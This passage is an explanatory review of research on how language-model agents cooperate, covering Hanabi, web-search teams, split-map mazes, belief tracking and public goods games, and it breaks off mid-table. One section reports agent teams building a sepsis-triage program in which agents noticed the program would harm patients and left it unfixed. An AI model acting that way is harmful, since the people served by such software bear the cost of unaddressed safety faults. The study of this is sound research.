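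Sherlock helped nearly all the reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-3-mini gained 2.7 points on average, and o4-mini gained 0.6. Sherlock hurt every other model except Mistral Medium 3, which seems to have known little about Hanabi beforehand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran without reasoning, lost 4.1 points, Grok-3 lost 3.9, and the GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4.

The drop may mean that only reasoning models can make use of detailed advice, but the prompts also differ in what the agent writes first. Under Watson, the agent writes its reasoning before rating each move, while Sherlock's template puts the ratings first. A reasoning model can think before it starts the template, but a direct responder has to rate a dozen or more moves before writing any analysis. Ramesh and colleagues noticed GPT-4.1 making mistakes of this kind and expect that putting the reasons first would bring the scores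 back to about the Watson level, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, at least part of the drop looks like an effect of test-time reasoning, which the template kept direct responders from doing before they rated the moves. The order can't explain the gap between the two groups under Watson, where every model could reason before choosing.

More computation does not automatically raise the score either. When Grok-3-mini produced five answers per turn and then picked one, it gained about 1.5 points under Watson in teams of three or more, but only about 0.1 under Sherlock, where its five answers tended to be nearly identical.

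Ramesh and colleagues also tried mixed teams under the Mycroft prompt. With that prompt, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points when playing with its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and otherwise only o4-mini scored in between, and in five-player games the one Grok-3-mini added about 1.7 points. This is encouraging, because older Hanabi programs that learned by playing with their own copies reached about 24 points in two-player games but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. But both models in the mixed teams are reasoning models, so the result doesn't show whether a reasoning model paired with an instruction-tuned one would also score in between.

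### Training a small model on Hanabi

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model that gave the useless hint, averaged 4.8 points under Sherlock before training. The same researchers then trained it in two ways, starting from the same checkpoint each time.

In the first, the model imitated answers that o3 and Grok-3-mini had given under the Sherlock prompt. Each answer contained move ratings, a fairly short justification and the chosen move. The score rose by about 21%, or one point, but only by 0.6 points when the researchers excluded the most extreme games. Most of the improvement came in two- and three-player games. In larger teams, the trained model was sometimes overconfident and lost all its lives early.

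Given the opening hand from the example, the imitating model hinted "1", and its partner played a 1 on the next turn. But the model wrote in its justification that the hint would point to exactly one card, when it points to two. It seems to have learned a good opening move without fully learning why it works.

The other method was reinforcement learning with a version of GRPO. The model saw about 6,000 saved situations from o3's games, each with o3's rating of the possible moves on a scale from −1 to 1. It made 16 attempts at each situation, each containing reasoning and a move, and the reward was the move's rating. Ramesh and colleagues gave no reward for correct formatting or for keeping track of the cards.

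Their version of GRPO compares each attempt with the average of the other 15. Suppose four attempts choose a hint that o3 rated at 0.9 and twelve choose one rated at 0.1. For a good attempt, the others average (3 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.1) / 15 = 0.26, so its advantage is 0.64 before rescaling. For a poor attempt, the others average 0.31, so its advantage is −0.21. These advantages apply to the reasoning as well as the move.

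This raised the Sherlock score by 156%, from 4.8 to 12.3. The trained model beat GPT-4.1, the best of the non-reasoning models, by 4.2 points and came within about three points of o4-mini. Its Mycroft score rose from 1.7 to 8.3. Each average comes from 20 games, and the larger models played with different shuffles, but the shuffles are unlikely to explain a gain of 7.5 points. The training result is less certain, because earlier runs with smaller batches had stalled and the final model came from one sequence of runs with the settings that worked.

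Imitation made the answers shorter in the published examples. During reinforcement learning with the Mycroft prompt, the answers grew until they exceeded the length limit, and the researchers had to restart the run with a higher one. The finished model wrote about 4,700 to 5,000 tokens per turn under Sherlock and 5,400 to 6,800 under Mycroft. Ramesh and colleagues attributed the growth to the model learning to reason more, and they used a version of GRPO that corrects a known bias towards longer answers.

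The experiment doesn't show that learning to reason caused the difference between the 156% gain and the 21% gain from learning to copy, because the two methods used different data. The imitating model saw only the answers that two players gave. The other model could also draw on ratings of the alternatives, including the bad ones, and it practised on Mycroft situations. The experiment also had no control arm that was rewarded with the same ratings for moves chosen without reasoning. Such an arm might have gained most of the 7.5 points too.

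The choice of starting model is also a problem. Ramesh and colleagues avoided the thinking variant of Qwen3-4B so that learned reasoning wouldn't make the new data harder to assess. But the "instruct" variant they used had already scored 48.7% on the 2025 AIME, so it had some reasoning ability too. The experiment therefore doesn't compare models with and without reasoning training, and it can't show whether the thinking variant would have gained more or less from the same ratings.

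That same score is some evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that practice on solo problems carries over to cooperation. The model solved nearly half the problems in a hard mathematics competition, yet averaged under five points out of 25 at Hanabi. But the model is small and may lack other things the game requires, such as a reliable memory for the rules.

The experiment does show some transfer from one cooperative task to another. In a group guessing game, ten copies of a model each propose a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The copies can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many players there are. They are told only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total rises by 50, so each has to allow for what the others will do. In two repetitions of 200 games, the share of games won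 rose from 61.0% to 73.0% and from 60.5% to 71.5%. The 95% margin on each difference is about 9 points, so the gain looks real.

The model's average score on AIME mathematics problems rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%, and the share it solved at least once in ten attempts stayed at 73.3%. The gain at guessing therefore didn't come from a general rise in problem-solving. But the model did get better at answering questions about the order of events in very long texts, from 37.2% to 43.6% at the greatest length. Better memory of earlier rounds would also help in the guessing game, so the improvement there may not be specific to teamwork. Since o3's ratings took the place of a teammate throughout, none of these results test online training with partners.

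### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing one model with and without reasoning avoids many of these problems, although it tests only the weakest version of the claim. *AgentWebBench* (Zhong, Shen and Xiong, 2026) turns web search into a team task. A user agent receives a question but can't read web pages itself, so it has to choose among 100 websites and send requests to their agents. Each of those agents searches only its own site and reports back.

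Zhong and colleagues first compared the Instruct and Thinking releases of Qwen3 at two sizes, 4 and 30 billion parameters. At both sizes, the Thinking release was better at finding pages and answering questions and sent fewer malformed requests, but it used more tokens. Because the two releases were trained separately, the comparison mixes the effect of training with that of reasoning at test time.

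DeepSeek-V3.2 has a setting that turns reasoning on or off, and the table shows its scores in both modes. The search score, from 0 to 100, is higher when the right page appears nearer the top of the first three results. The question score is the percentage of correct answers.

| Set-up | Search, off | Search, on | Questions, off | Questions, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent searches everything | 49.4 | 49.0 | 15.1 | 24.5 |
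| Software picks the sites, a tool searches them | 33.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.8 |
| The agent picks the sites, a tool searches them | 20.1 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 24.5 |
| The agent picks the sites, site agents search them | 12.3 | 33.4 | 17.0 | 30.2 |

The top row is close to the solo condition in the split-map task, since one agent has access to everything. The bottom row shows the team. For search, reasoning made no difference to the solo score but nearly tripled the team's, and the collaboration gap fell from 37 points to 16. This is a very clean result, since better solo search can't explain the team's gain.

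In the third row, the agent has to choose websites but doesn't deal with other agents, and reasoning still added 15 points. So most of the team's 21-point gain came from deciding where to look. The remaining 6 points are the best estimate of how much reasoning helped the exchange with other agents. Replacing the search tool with site agents lowered the score by 8 points without reasoning and by fewer than 2 with it. Some of this difference could also come from formatting, if DeepSeek-V3.2 sends fewer malformed requests when it reasons, as the Qwen3 models did.

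Reasoning raised accuracy on questions by 13 percentage points for the team and 15 for the agent with only a tool, so there is no sign that reasoning helps more when an agent has partners. But there were only 53 questions, and the team's gain was seven more correct answers.

Conversation plays a larger part in the three two-player games that Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) used in *The Price of Thought*. In Clean Up, each player sees only their own grid of objects, and the two have to move the objects until the grids match. This is a pure shared-goal task and the closest of the three to the split map. In Air Balloon Survival, the players agree on which items to keep in a sinking balloon, without seeing how much the other values each one. In Deal or No Deal, they divide a set of items with hidden values. The players' goal is to maximise their joint score in half of the Deal or No Deal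 games, and their own score in the other half.

Two copies of the same model played together, in English, German and Italian. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of games the players completed without breaking the rules, multiplied by the quality of the result.

| Model | What changes | Off | On | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Mode | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Mode | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
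| Claude 4 | Mode | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Nemotron 9B | Mode | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3 80B | Separate releases | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Separate releases | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

Among the models whose reasoning could be turned on and off, all but the smallest did considerably better with it on. In the English version of Clean Up, GPT-5 went from 75.2 to 99.8, while Claude 4 rose only from 81.9 to 85.5. Claude's biggest gain, from 26.2 to 83.8, came in the balloon game, where players have to add up weights and search through combinations of items. Hakimov and colleagues didn't measure how well each model solves the same puzzles alone, so some of these gains may have come from better arithmetic.

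The gains were expensive. GPT-5 cost almost four times as much with reasoning as without it. The Thinking release of Qwen3 wrote almost four times as many tokens as most other models, and 60% of its sampled reasoning traces contained loops in which it repeated the same thought or action at least three times. GPT-5 mini scored within two points of GPT-5 for much less money. No model without reasoning received an equally large budget to use in another way, such as for longer discussions with its partner.

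The Llama row is the most interesting one for the bolder version of the claim. Its "on" model is Llama 3.3 after DeepSeek trained it to imitate R1's reasoning, so the two models share a lineage. The team score was much lower after this training, falling from 28.1 to 4.1 in English Clean Up. One possible reason is that DeepSeek's training examples were almost all single-round. The trained model also got stuck in loops in about a third of its sampled traces and sometimes switched between several languages within one trace. The score counts broken rules, so part of the drop may come from an inability to follow the protocol, but the model was still a worse partner after learning to reason at length.

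### Do reasoning models track beliefs better?

When reasoning helps a team, it may do so by improving theory of mind. The Hanabi results are some evidence that tracking beliefs matters. Under the Mycroft prompt, each agent had to write down what every player could know about their cards, and another model checked these notes against the truth in a few five-player games. Grok-3-mini scored 0.57 for the accuracy of its deductions and o4-mini scored 0.33. Grok-3-mini also played Hanabi better under this prompt, but the comparison covers only two models, both of them reasoning models.

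Another result suggests the opposite. Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3-mini play one shuffle of the deck ten times with an earlier benchmark's prompt, which listed what each card could still be. This list in effect tells the agent what every player knows. The agent averaged 14.5 with the list and 15.4 without it. The difference may well be noise, but there is no sign that the agent lacked the information in the list.

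Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) directly studied the effect of training in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, using the false-belief test, which psychologists developed for children. In a typical story, Anna puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Ben then moves it to a drawer. A child who understands that Anna didn't see the move will say that she thinks the book is in the box. In a control version, Anna stays and watches, so her belief is true.

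The researchers tested 17 base, instruct and reasoning models on 192 variants of such stories. Some variants mentioned Anna's belief explicitly at the end ("Anna thinks the book is in the …"), while others left it implicit ("Anna goes to get the book from the …"). The researchers measured which location the model assigned the higher probability as the next word. This required no written reasoning from the models, so the test shows how training had changed their weights.

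Compared with base models, instruct models gained 0.33 on the log-odds scale and reasoning models gained 0.74. A model that starts at 50% would rise to about 58% with the first gain and 68% with the second. These gains fit the explanation. But the reasoning models did much worse than this on implicit false beliefs, with a penalty of 1.09, while instruct models got a bonus of 0.37. The reasoning models also did worse on true beliefs.

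These models seem to have picked up a shortcut. People often say "Anna thinks" when Anna is wrong, so the word "thinks" pushes a model towards answering with a place where the book is not. That answer is right in a false-belief story but wrong when Anna saw everything. At the end of pretraining, the largest model in Olmo 2, the family that preceded Olmo 3, was right about explicit false beliefs 98% of the time and about explicit true beliefs only 35% of the time. In a smaller Olmo 2 model, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity that corresponds to the explicit wording. Adding it to implicit stories made the model better at false beliefs and worse at true ones, as expected if the model uses this shortcut. Instruction tuning reduced the dependence on wording, while reasoning training increased it.

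For teamwork, the implicit cases matter most. When A proposes the northern bridge, B has to infer that A only believes the bridge is open, because A doesn't say so. On this evidence, reasoning training makes a model less reliable at immediately understanding such situations, though it might do better if it could write out who saw what, which the test didn't allow. The reasoning and instruct variants were also trained with different companies' methods, and the estimate for reasoning models is fairly uncertain. Still, better belief tracking in the weights looks like a weak explanation for the gains in team games.

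### Arguing with oneself

Another explanation is that reasoning training gives a model practice at something like a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with answers from instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. Another language model judged whether each response to more than 8,000 problems contained features of a dialogue. At equal length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than answers from DeepSeek-V3, its instruction-tuned counterpart, to include questions and answers, 21 points more likely to include shifts in perspective and 19 points more likely to include the reconciliation of conflicting views. The differences were larger for QwQ.

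Kim and colleagues also tried to show that these habits cause better reasoning. In a small Llama model trained to imitate R1, they found a pattern of internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then tested the model on 1,024 puzzles from Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a player can answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening other patterns associated with conversation also helped, but much less.

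In a further experiment, base models received rewards only for correct answers and the right layout. They started to question themselves and change perspective without being shown any examples of dialogue. Models first trained on reasoning written as dialogue then improved faster than models first trained on monologues. If this is right, solo training could help models cooperate, because a model working by itself on mathematics also practises asking questions, raising objections and reconciling different views.

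The weak point of these experiments is that they measure only the accuracy of a single model. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its work much more often, so the gain at Countdown may have come from checking, with the conversational tone as a side effect. In a differently worded abstract on Google's research site, Kim and colleagues attribute over 60% of the reasoning models' advantage to conversational behaviour, including its effect on habits such as checking. That figure comes from a statistical model of how behaviours correlate with correct answers, which is weaker evidence than the steering experiment.

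In an internal debate, unlike a real one, all the voices draw on the same prompt, so none can supply information the others lack. If the question comes up of whether the northern bridge is open, no voice has B's map. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's analysis of the Hanabi hand, for example, is full of "but", "however" and "alternatively", and reverses its decision several times. It never considers that its partner can't see the cards. Arguing with itself helped the model look for a legal move, but all sides of the argument shared the same mistake.

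A better test would strengthen the surprise pattern in two agents that each hold half of a map. If practice at internal debate carries over to working with another agent, they should ask each other more questions and object more often to bad routes, and the team's score should rise by more than the solo score. If the pattern mainly promotes checking, both scores should rise by about the same amount.

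## Where conversations between agents break down

To find out why a team fails, researchers have to read what its members wrote to each other. Hanabi is poorly suited to this because its players can only give hints. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) let agents talk freely about a task very similar to the split map.

Two agents have to walk through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each has a text map of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show every cell. The agents move one step at a time, both have to agree on each step before taking it, and a step into a wall ends the game. The researchers prescribed no message format except a phrase to use on reaching the goal, so the agents had to work out for themselves how to name a cell.

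Davidson and colleagues had 32 models each play 100 games with a copy of itself, with at most 50 turns per game. Each model also solved mazes alone, sometimes with the complete map and sometimes with both half-hidden maps. In the second case, it had to combine the maps, as a pair would, but didn't have to talk to anyone.

The score is the share of the route that the team covered:

$$\frac{a - b}{a}$$

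Here *a* is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and *b* is the remaining distance to the goal from the last valid position. A team that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. A team that ends up further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

### One cell with two names

In one game between two copies of Grok-3, the first agent wrote each cell as (row, column) without saying so, while the second used (column, row). Their opening descriptions seemed to agree because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), read the same either way.

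The first agent could see that the cell to the right of the start was open. It called this cell (1,2) and proposed moving there. Only the second agent could see that the cell below the start was a wall, and it also called that cell (1,2). It therefore objected that (1,2) was a wall and suggested moving down to (2,1), which the first agent had wrongly listed as clear. The first agent apologised and agreed, and the pair walked into the wall.

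The agents had a good clue that something was wrong. Both maps showed the same maze, so a cell couldn't be open on one and a wall on the other. The first agent noted that (1,2) was a path on its own map, but it assumed that a wall on either map settled the matter and never asked what its partner meant by (1,2). This is the same problem as "the northern bridge". Each agent's inference was reasonable given what it took the coordinates to mean, but they failed because they never discussed that meaning.

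### Which models lost the most

Half the models solved complete mazes almost perfectly on their own. About a third did clearly worse when they had to combine two partial maps, and nearly all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The models rarely failed because they ran out of turns. The table shows some scores for same-model teams.

| Model | Type | Average score | Mazes fully solved |
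|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-3-mini | Reasoning | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct responder | 0.55 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | Direct responder | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Direct responder | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Reasoning | 0.38 | 5% |

GPT-5's few failures weren't real ones. It had named cells in a style that the grading software couldn't read.

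Larger models and reasoning models tended to do better. Davidson and colleagues mention two exceptions, Grok-3 and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), which both did worse than Grok-3-mini. They are exceptions to the pattern for size but not for reasoning, since Grok-3-mini is a reasoning model and the other two are direct responders. GPT-5 nano fits the reasoning pattern less well, because it is a reasoning model and its copies worked together about as badly as those of GPT-4.1 mini.

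GPT-5 nano is also a distilled model, one trained to imitate a larger model from the same developer. Distilled models generally lost a lot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.84 with its own copy, while the distilled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.36. Davidson and colleagues suspect that current methods of distillation lose some of the ability to collaborate. If so, training models to reason by imitation could have the same effect, which would fit with the Llama model that became a worse partner after learning to imitate R1. However, distilled models are usually also small, so their size could be the cause, and GPT-5 mini scored 0.86 even though the researchers count it as distilled too. The best evidence that size alone isn't the problem is Grok-3-mini, a small model that was reportedly not distilled, but it is only one model.

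The instructions may have widened the difference between reasoning models and direct responders. They told the agents that the game was timed and would go on a leaderboard, "so hurry up!" A reasoning model can think at length and then send a short message, while a direct responder that hurries may skip planning. The solo prompt contained the same line, but a solo agent got a chance to review its answer before submitting it.

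### The opening message

Strong and weak pairs communicated differently from the first message onward. When o3 opened a game, it stated that the top-left cell was row 0, column 0, and listed what its map showed at all 36 positions. It then asked about particular hidden cells and checked where its partner was. When GPT-4.1 mini opened a game, it explained the symbols on its map and suggested that both agents describe what they could see near the start, but it did not set up a system for naming cells.

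A mixed team of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one game, GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a move to the right. It got agreement and a proposal for another step from o3, which named cells by row and column but never laid out its map. The agents seem to copy each other's style, so a poor opening can make a strong partner perform worse.

To test the effect of the opening, Davidson and colleagues let o3 write the first message and then replaced o3 with a copy of GPT-4.1 mini. That one message substantially raised the score of a team that otherwise consisted of two weak agents. o3 had seen only half of the maze when it wrote the message, so it couldn't have given away the route. The method also worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When two weak agents started the game and o3 took over later, o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

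GPT-4.1 mini could evidently use a shared coordinate system once it had one, but it rarely set one up. This is a much smaller deficit than being unable to cooperate, but training on solo problems doesn't reward a model for learning to set up a shared system.

The researchers also looked for this pattern across 53 pairings, with 50 conversations from each. Language models labelled whether each agent had confirmed the start and goal, shared its map and tried to merge the two maps. These labels and a bonus for merging early gave a grounding score from 0 to 1, which correlated at 0.69 with the maze score. Planning more than three moves ahead was associated with a maze score 0.24 higher in fully grounded conversations, but made no detectable difference in conversations without any grounding. If that relationship is causal, better planning from reasoning training would do little for a pair that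 hasn't first merged its maps. But the data are observational, and Davidson and colleagues warn that an unmeasured difference between the models could explain part of the pattern.

### Reasoning models with weaker partners

Unlike the mixed Hanabi teams, some of the maze teams paired a reasoning model with a direct responder. These pairs usually scored between the two models' same-model teams. Two copies of Grok-3-mini scored 0.90, and two copies of GPT-4.1 scored 0.55. Together, the two models scored 0.82 when Grok-3-mini spoke first and 0.66 when GPT-4.1 did.

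In one game, Grok-3-mini followed up on a contradiction, whereas the Grok-3 agent had let one pass. Its partner, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected a move, saying that cell (2,2) was a wall. Grok-3-mini went back to the map Gemini had shared earlier, pointed out that it showed (2,2) as open, and asked again. Gemini replied that it had misread its own map.

A model that scores badly with a copy of itself can still work well with a different model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.48 with itself but 0.86 when Gemini 2.5 Flash opened the game. Two copies of Claude sometimes got stuck asking each other to confirm the previous move, or split up to explore separately, which the grading software counted as a failure.

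### Combining information and coordinating

Mazes are only one kind of task, and one in which coordinates are unusually easy to confuse. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the same method to 32 tasks and 11 models. Their measure for a model *M* on a task *T* is

$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M,T) - s_{\text{team}}(M,T)$$

This is the collaboration gap under another name. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each average comes from 50 runs.

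The tasks fall into three groups. Spatial tasks include mazes and routes through one-way streets, relational tasks include questions about family trees and networks, and constraint tasks include seating plans and meeting schedules. Sun and colleagues chose problems that a single agent can usually solve, so that a low team score would suggest a problem with the teamwork.

They also gave one agent both partial views, just as Davidson and colleagues had done. This divides the loss into two steps.

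| | Spatial | Relational | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all the information | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both partial views | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two agents, one view each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |
| Share of the loss from coordinating | 85% | 86% | 80% |

On spatial tasks, a single agent scores 0.049 lower when it has to combine two views. Dividing the views between two agents lowers the score by another 0.273, which is 85% of the total drop of 0.322.

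Sun and colleagues conclude that the teams' problem isn't a lack of reasoning, but their control isn't enough to show this. It rules out the possibility that teams fail because two partial views are hard to combine. But an agent in a team also has to describe its view accurately in words, keep track of an agreed position over many turns and work out what its partner doesn't know. These tasks all take reasoning, and a single agent with both views doesn't have to do any of them. Better reasoning could still reduce the part of the loss attributed to coordination in the table.

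More capable models lost less of their solo score when they worked in a team. The weakest lost about half, while GPT-5 averaged 0.994 alone and 0.932 in a team. On constraint tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone.

Mixed teams scored higher than the average of their members' scores. GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.352 with its own copy, and the midpoint between its score and GPT-5's is 0.642. Together they scored 0.756 when GPT-4.1 nano spoke first and 0.706 when GPT-5 did. This order effect is the opposite of the one Davidson and colleagues found with o3, and it nearly vanished when GPT-4.1 nano worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A strong opening may matter most in tasks like the maze, where agents can easily name the same place in different ways.

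### Four stages at which a conversation can fail

Sun and colleagues gathered 700 descriptions of failed conversations, sorted them into clusters, and arranged the clusters in four stages. They then had a language model judge whether each conversation had completed each stage.

The earliest stage is making grounded claims, meaning that every fact an agent states comes from its own view or from something its partner said. In one run on a street map, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent listed walls that didn't exist because it had swapped the rows and columns of its own map, much as the Grok-3 agents had confused theirs. Its partner saw no walls in its own view, so it had nothing to compare the list with. The partner corrected the coordinates in the next message but didn't correct the list of walls, and the false walls affected the route.

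Agents also have to ask their partners for information they lack. Two copies of GPT-4o mini each had six clues to a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. They took turns sharing a clue and drawing conclusions from the clues so far. Neither asked the other for a missing fact, and they got only one of the 12 answers right.

Once the agents have the facts, they have to combine both views before they act. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed to do this in a maze. One proposed a first step, the other agreed, and after four messages they announced that they had finished. Neither had written down a merged map or any plan beyond the first step.

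At the last stage, the partner recomputes the answer before accepting it, as when B checks the northern bridge in the split-map example before agreeing to it. In another maze, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent wrote out a combined map, proposed a route and ended the game in a single message. The route went through a cell that the agent's own map marked as a wall. Its partner would probably have caught the mistake by retracing the route, but it never got a turn.

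Two thirds of failed conversations missed at least two of the four stages, and combining the views was never the only stage missing. But 13% had completed all four, so the stages don't account for every failure. Four human experts labelled 100 of the conversations. They agreed with each other fairly well about questions and combined views, but less well about whether every claim was grounded, which is hard to judge in a long transcript.

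### How much a prompt recovers

If the agents fail because they skip these steps, telling them to do the steps should help. Sun and colleagues added four instructions to the prompt:

- Give the source of every factual claim, either your own view or a particular message from your partner.
- Ask your partner a specific question in your second message.
- Write out the combined information before proposing an answer.
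- Before either agent ends the task, the other has to show its own recalculation.

Together, these raised the average team score by 0.079 (95% margin of 0.031) and recovered 38% of the loss, with 27% recovered on spatial tasks and 53% on constraint tasks. A separate average over 31 tasks rose only from 0.402 to 0.439, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. The low starting score suggests that most of the models in that comparison were weak.

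Removing only the instruction to recalculate cut the gain from 0.079 to 0.027, while removing only the instruction to combine both views left it at 0.075. This was surprising because, in the original conversations, combining views had been the best single predictor of how much a team lost. Perhaps agents that have to show a recalculation end up combining the views anyway, or perhaps combining views was mainly a sign of a capable team. The margins of error overlap a good deal, so this evidence isn't strong enough to justify dropping any of the instructions.

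Even weak models could do some of the missing asking and checking when the prompt told them to, so at least part of this behaviour is available without further training. The loss falls as models become more capable, but that doesn't show that reasoning training is the cause. Training might still be valuable if it makes a model ask and check unprompted, though a developer could get some of the same benefit by adding a few sentences to the prompt.

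One could test this by adding the four instructions to both arms of the crossed design. If reasoning training mainly teaches good conversational habits, the instructions should help the instruction-tuned team more and narrow the difference between the arms. If training makes the agents better at the steps, most of the difference should remain.

The prompt may also have worked partly by making the agents write out their reasoning to each other. It reduced the average number of turns from 18.2 to 15.9 but increased the amount of text by 43%. A direct responder that has to write out a recalculation for its partner produces something very like a chain of thought. Some of the gain may therefore come from reasoning at test time, which fits the mildest version of the claim. Sun and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asked for equally long messages with other content, so their results don't show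 how much.

The maze games and the larger set of tasks cannot isolate the effect of training, because both groups of researchers compared finished models. Davidson and colleagues included DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but as in Hanabi, those models differ both in their training and in whether they reason at test time. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, came closer by fine-tuning the same Llama model with and without written reasoning. Pairs that could both share and request information won 59% of their games with written reasoning and 27% without it, but the models trained with reasoning also used it at test time.

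### Agents that check less in a team

All these teams had two members with equal roles. Companies more often divide a job between a manager and several specialists, which creates another way for checking to fail. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. The agents in each team all ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

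In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

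The share of sepsis cases caught was often much lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five models), 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models tend to lose less in two-agent puzzles, but that pattern doesn't carry over to these teams.

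Srinivasan and colleagues looked for signs of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. All three happened less often in teams. Across the five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher on safety than teams in the sepsis task. The difference shrank to 0.168 after the researchers accounted for testing and noticing, and to 0.039 after they also accounted for attempts at a fix. The three behaviours together statistically explain 84% of the gap. This is a correlation, and in the news task it held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

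The biggest drop was in attempts at a fix, which suggests that agents often saw a problem and left it alone. They were probably following instructions, since each programmer was assigned one part of the program and developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned task. More careful reasoning wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent could reason correctly that the fault lay in someone else's part.

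Some obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Having agents review each other's work often made little difference, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. A group chat helped somewhat with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, was more effective. It worked best when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, this combination brought every model's team back to about the level of a single agent or better.

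Srinivasan and colleagues found similar results when teams wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients, though mainly with the older Opus 4.1. They tested only Claude models. Still, the remedy, like the most useful instruction in the prompt from Sun and colleagues, assigned the check to a particular agent. Sun and colleagues' instruction required one agent to recalculate the answer before the other could finish.

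## Helping at a cost, and helping for free

Agents gain nothing by letting a partner down in a maze or a game of Hanabi, but they do gain by it in a social dilemma. Economists often study social dilemmas with a public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each. Each decides, without knowing the others' choices, whether to keep the points or put all of them into a group project. The organiser doubles the points in the project and splits them evenly between the four players, including any who gave nothing.

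A contributed point becomes two points for the group, but the giver gets only a quarter of that back, or 0.5 points. If *k* of the other three players contribute, a player earns

$$\text{keep: } 100 + 50k \qquad\qquad \text{contribute: } 50(k+1) = 50 + 50k$$

Keeping the points earns a player 50 more than contributing them, whether *k* is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Four players who work this out and care only about their own points end up with 100 each. If they had all contributed, they would have had 200 each. Taking a share of the project without contributing is called free-riding.

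The calculation gives a different result for an agent with other aims. An agent that contributes loses 50 points, and the other three players gain 150 between them. If the agent values a point for someone else at *w* times a point of its own, contributing is worth −50 + 150*w*, which is positive when *w* is above one third. So an agent can care about itself nearly three times as much as about anyone else and still conclude, by careful reasoning, that it should contribute. So it matters what aim, if any, the experimenters gave the models.

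### More steps, less giving

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave models this game. The prompt explained the rules and said that everything else, such as preferable strategies and future interaction, was uncertain. It didn't tell the models whether to care about their own points or the group's.

One experiment varied only how GPT-4o answered, with 100 trials per condition. When the model answered in a single step, its cooperation rate was 0.96. When it had to write a list of reasoning steps first, the rate fell steeply as the list grew to five or six steps, and was 0.33 with 15. In one five-step trial, the model clarified the objective, went through the consequences of contributing and of keeping, compared them, and finished by considering uncertainty and ensuring its self-interest, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

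Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation by more than half. This is weaker evidence, because the model started at 96% cooperation, so almost any change would lower the rate if the request made it doubt its answer. Both experiments examine test-time reasoning in an instruction-tuned model, so they can't show what reasoning training does.

Li and Shirado's other experiment compared released models, and people often cite it as if it showed the same thing. It used a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players can keep 100 points or give them to the other, who receives double. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

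| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
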